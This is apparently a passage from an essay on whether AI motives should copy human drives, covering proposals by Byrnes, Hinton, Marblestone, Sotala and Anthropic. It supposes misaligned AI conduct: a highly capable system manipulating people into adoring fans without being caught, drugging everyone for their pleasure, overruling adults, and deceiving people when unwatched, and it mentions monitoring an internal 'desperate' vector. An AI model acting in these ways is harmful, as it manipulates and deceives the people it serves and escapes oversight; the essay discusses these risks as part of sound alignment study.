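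Human drives also evolved among people of roughly equal power. Someone who deceives friends to win their admiration risks being caught and losing them. A system far more capable than the people around it might never be caught, and Byrnes imagines one that satisfies its desire for approval by turning people into adoring fans. He is unsure how likely this is. People sometimes act well for the sake of Jesus or a fictional hero, whom they cannot manipulate, so pride can motivate good behavior even when there is no chance of being caught. Byrnes thinks machines could have this kind of pride, but only with the right design.

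Removing the desire for approval and keeping only sympathy would not be safe either. Sympathy makes other people's pleasure rewarding, and a powerful system with no other motive might keep everyone on a heroin drip. Most people would refuse the drip because they care about more than how they feel.

Copying people still has some advantage, because we have thousands of years of experience with how human motives go wrong and none with how an entirely new kind of motive would. That advantage shrinks as a machine's powers and circumstances become less like ours.

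### Choosing which drives to copy

Byrnes would keep sympathy and the desire for approval, and set the machine to treat everyone as a friend, so that spite never arises. He thinks concern for victims and some planning would be enough for it to stand up to bullies. A harder problem is that a machine that had never felt spite might fail to notice it in others, because in his account people recognise emotions partly by using their own. He suggests including such emotions weakly, or only during training, or finding some other way for the machine to recognise them.

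The machine would also need a rule for whom to care about. Human concern seems to start with simple cues such as faces and voices, so people can feel concern for a teddy bear but not for a stranger. A machine that relied on similar cues might spend resources on a teddy bear too. Byrnes currently favours a system that strongly dislikes being confused and comes to take pride in explaining things honestly, even when listeners would prefer to hear something else. He expects this plan to fail, but he likes the other plans even less.

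Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested a different drive, the maternal instinct of mammals. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone reports that Hinton has become more hopeful about AI because this instinct lets a baby strongly influence a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. A crying baby gets fed, for example, because its mother finds the crying hard to ignore. The comparison is appealing because there are few other cases in which the weaker party has so much control.

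But maternal care suits infants, who can't judge their own interests. A good mother takes bleach away from a toddler, but adults would not want a machine to overrule them as freely. Maternal instinct is also partial, and a bear may attack a person who comes between her and her cub. The instinct also needs a way to identify the young. A gosling can become attached to a boot instead of its mother, and a machine with a maternal instinct could similarly care for the wrong thing. Hinton describes the relationship he wants but doesn't give a mechanism that would produce it.

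Marblestone thinks neuroscience might find the mechanism. In his view, AI researchers largely know how to build networks and make them learn, but have neglected the signals that determine what they learn. Much of the brain's complexity seems to serve those signals. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates most of the innate machinery. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different teaching signals to different parts of the brain's learning centre. Marblestone proposes mapping these circuits and comparing related species with different social instincts. If one species is friendly and its close relative is not, the differences between their circuits may show what friendliness requires.

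The work would need very large brain-mapping projects, and Marblestone expects it to take more than a few years. He also warns that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not transfer to a superintelligence, and that Byrnes's theory may be of little use for AI safety if language models keep improving without becoming more like brains. Mapping is still the least risky of these proposals, because researchers can learn what a drive does in an animal before anyone puts it into a machine.

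Anthropic suggests a quicker way to select emotions, through the text used in pretraining. A model seems to get its emotional patterns from that text, so developers could include more examples of people who stay calm under pressure and are warm without giving way on everything. They could also monitor the "desperate" vector while a model works and check its output more closely when the vector's activity rises. Both ideas fit current models well, but neither addresses Byrnes's worry about later training that rewards something else.

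### Understanding people and being moved to help them

The sentimentalists are right that describing a value differs from having a reason to act on it. Premise 4 is the weak step in the argument, because a reason to serve people can come from something quite unlike their own drives. A system that serves people needs an accurate model of those drives and a stable motive to help.

Sotala's proposal shows how a machine might accurately model a person's values without finding the same things rewarding itself. The machine would first map what the person finds rewarding, such as food, company or a sense of competence. It would then work out which concepts have come to feel good or bad to that person, and use the results to rank possible outcomes. When unsure about an unfamiliar outcome, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it.

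A map like this is equally useful to a carer and a con artist. Sotala therefore adds a rule that applies the person's values to the machine's actions as well as to their results. If a woman would hate to have her brain altered to make her happier, the machine must not do it, however happy she would be afterwards. The rule protects her only if the machine is disposed to follow it, and knowing her values better does not create that disposition.

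The disposition could come from a reward for meeting her needs, or perhaps from imitation that later training has reinforced. Either way, the machine would not have to get thirsty, want admiration or fear death. The important test is whether it keeps helping when that means giving something up, when nobody is watching, and when deceiving her would earn more reward. Human drives often fail under those conditions, so resembling people would not be enough to make the motive stable.

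A zookeeper can keep a python healthy for thirty years without ever wanting a warm rock or a whole rat himself. He has to know what the python needs and keep coming to work. He may do it because he likes snakes or because the zoo pays him, and the python does equally well either way as long as the pay continues. If the zoo runs out of money, a keeper who works only for the pay may leave.
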